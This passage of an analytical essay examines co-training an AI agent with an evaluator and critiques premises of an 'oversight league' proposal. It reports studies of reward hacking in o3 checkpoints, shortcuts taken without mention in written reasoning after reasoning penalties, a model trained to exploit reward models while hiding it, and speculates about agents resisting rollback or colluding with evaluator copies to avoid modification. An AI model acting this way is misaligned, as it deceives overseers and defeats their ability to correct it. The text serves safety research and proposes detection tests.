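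These are good reasons to think that reinforcement learning *can* produce score-seeking, but not that it always does. The checkpoints came from one run, and the released o3 also had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. One course project can't overturn the o3 result, but it makes the result look less general.

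Neither study used a co-trained evaluator. An agent trained against a series of evaluators might be more or less sensitive to graders than o3 was.

#### Reading the agent's reasoning

Some of an agent's thoughts about the grader are easy to find in its written reasoning. When asked for a random odd number, a late o3 checkpoint noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

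But a model can act on beliefs it never writes down. In tests designed to reveal score-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

Penalising such thoughts can make them harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

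A penalty on written reasoning makes the penalised words less likely, and they can disappear while the model keeps taking the shortcut, so the result doesn't prove that the model set out to hide anything. A model that was seeking a high score would produce the same figures for a different reason. Either way, a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Baker and colleagues' monitor failed in the same way once its judgements affected the reward.

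Developers can practise detecting score-seeking on a model whose aim they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model for this purpose, trained to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it does so. An auditing method that can't find this model's aim is unlikely to detect score-seeking in an agent whose aim nobody knows.

### Whether an overtaken evaluator can catch up

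Bricman's fifth premise is that any lead the agent gains over the evaluator is permanent. If the agent can simulate the evaluator internally and game it, Bricman considers the contest lost. The main reason given is that the evaluator is a short-sighted judge with no plans of its own, so it is poorly placed to catch up.

For ordinary co-training this seems to be wrong, because the evaluator doesn't have to detect its own mistakes to be corrected. It is trained on labels that record who wrote each output. Suppose the evaluator gives an agent's abstract probability $D$ of being a reference. The abstract is labeled as the agent's, so the loss is $-\log(1-D)$. The slope of this loss with respect to the evaluator's log-odds score is $D$, so the correction is stronger when the evaluator is more wrong. An abstract with $D = 0.9$ pushes the score down nine times as hard as one with $D = 0.1$.

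This fits the experiments. Bou and colleagues' evaluator and the one in Ma and colleagues' run of ordinary GAD both lost ground to the agent at times and then recovered. Neither would have recovered if every small lead were permanent.

Without its store of old answers, RARO's evaluator got stuck calling every comparison a tie. If every sampled verdict is a tie, every reward is the same, so GRPO gives the evaluator nothing to learn from. That would explain why it didn't recover, and this explanation has more to do with the training method than with the agent's ability. Training the evaluator directly on the labels would still correct it.

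#### When the loss could be permanent

The premise is more plausible if the agent's bad behaviour never reaches the evaluator's training data, as in the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described. In that case, training the evaluator on more of the agent's good behaviour wouldn't help.

The risk that an agent will save a trick for later depends as much on what the agent aims for as on how far it is ahead of the evaluator. An agent that cares only about its current score is less dangerous in this respect because it has no reason to wait. It uses the trick during training, where the output becomes a negative example.

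A loss could also be permanent if the agent does something irreversible, such as spending money or damaging the system that trains it. Bricman worries about an agent that interferes with both its own updates and the evaluator's. An agent that can only write abstracts for a training program has far fewer opportunities to do such things than one with access to a company's computers.

#### Ways back

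Developers decide which model trains, a large advantage that the premise leaves out. They can stop training the agent and keep training the evaluator on everything the agent wrote while it was ahead. GAD did something similar before adversarial training began, when it kept the agent fixed and trained only the evaluator.

They can also restore an earlier checkpoint of the agent. This helps only if they repair the evaluator too, since otherwise the restored agent would probably find the same trick again. They must also know how far back to go. In *Cooper* the frozen evaluator's scores jumped at about step 120, which is an obvious place to look. The change in o3 was more gradual, and even the early checkpoint showed a 16-point gap in the promise test, so restoring it would have reduced the problem but not removed it. Bricman adds that a capable agent might resist being restored.

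A fresh evaluator would not have the blind spots that the old one acquired during co-training. If it started from the same base model and trained on the same data, though, it would probably share many of the old one's other blind spots. A model from another family is a better choice, but Zhou's panel of models from three families still unanimously accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training.

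The most dependable help is evidence that neither model produced, such as a hospital's own record of how many patients it treats. Developers can check a random sample of the agent's outputs against it. If a trick appears in a share $s$ of outputs and the check always recognises it, the chance of finding at least one case among $n$ outputs is

$$1 - (1-s)^n.$$

Checking 300 outputs gives developers a 95% chance of catching a trick that appears in one output in a hundred. For the same chance of catching a trick ten times rarer, they need to check about 3,000. These figures don't hold if the agent can tell which outputs will be checked, which is why Christiano wanted the comparisons to happen at unpredictable times.

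Most of the evidence concerns prevention. For example, true answers on 1% of prompts kept one evaluator from collapsing, but that experiment didn't start with an evaluator that had already collapsed. A direct test of the fifth premise would deliberately let an agent get well ahead of its evaluator, then compare how much of the gaming remained after each of these remedies.

### Whether the agent and the evaluator could collude

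Everything so far assumes that the evaluator is trying to catch the agent. Bricman considers whether the two might instead cooperate, with the evaluator giving generous scores, and rules this out for two reasons. The evaluator's objective is to judge accurately, and inflated scores would make it less accurate. The game is also zero-sum, so the agent and the evaluator can't both win.

In the game of Goodfellow and colleagues this is correct, because one network's gain is the other's loss. But practical schemes often depart from that game. Here are the rewards for each verdict in RARO's mathematics tasks:

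| Verdict | Evaluator's reward | Agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent's answer is better | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

A tie gives the agent and evaluator a higher combined reward than any other verdict. If the evaluator would otherwise pick the expert's answer half the time, each expects a reward of 0.5 from a firm verdict and gets more from a tie. Both gain from ties when the evaluator's accuracy would otherwise be between 40% and 55%. Above 55%, the evaluator gets more reward from a firm verdict, so the rewards don't encourage leniency when it can reliably tell the agent's answers from the expert's. Cai and colleagues added ties to stabilize training. The reward scheme isn't evidence that their models colluded, but it does show that a small change to the rewards can create an outcome that increases both models'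 rewards.

#### Two roles in one model

RARO's agent and evaluator also share all their weights. GRPO gives each role's outputs credit only for that role's reward, so the evaluator is not rewarded for colluding with the agent. When an answer earns a high score, the update makes that answer more likely but gives no credit to the verdict that produced the score. If a generous verdict lowers the evaluator's own reward, the update makes that verdict less likely, even though it raised the agent's reward.

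Shared weights can still carry habits from one role to the other. A model that learns to write in an authoritative tone may also learn to give that tone higher scores when it evaluates. The evaluator's reward should correct this on examples with known labels, but there may be nothing to correct it on other examples.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows what can happen without an opposing reward. A small Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so nothing directly encouraged high ratings and nothing discouraged them. The 60 runs produced very different results. One model learned to announce that its draft was complete, well structured and worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it isn't a zero-sum game, so it doesn't contradict Bricman.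 But it suggests that the safety comes from the evaluator's separate reward for accuracy, and that a model grading itself without one can drift a long way.

#### What the rewards leave out

Even a perfectly zero-sum game rules out less than Bricman hopes, because each side can make the judge's work harder without the other's cooperation. Kenton and colleagues' debates were zero-sum, yet both sides learned to bluff against the weakened judge.

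The larger gap in Bricman's reply is that "zero-sum" describes the rewards, and a model trained on a reward need not care about it. The same point was the best answer to Turner, but here it counts against the oversight league. Suppose the agent and the evaluator are copies of one model that has somehow come to want to avoid modification. They could then share an aim that the game doesn't reward, and both could benefit from an arrangement that lowers the reward of one of them. Training would discourage this arrangement wherever the evaluator's leniency contradicted a label, but not in cases without labels, which include most of what the agent does after deployment.

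None of the co-training experiments shows any sign of such an arrangement, and most of their evaluators are probably too simple for it. A classifier that outputs one number has little capacity to plan. The possibility deserves more attention when the evaluator is a capable model that reasons before giving a verdict, particularly if it is the same model as the agent. Developers could test for it by giving the evaluator work with known faults, telling it sometimes that a copy of itself wrote the work and sometimes that an unrelated author did, and comparing the scores.
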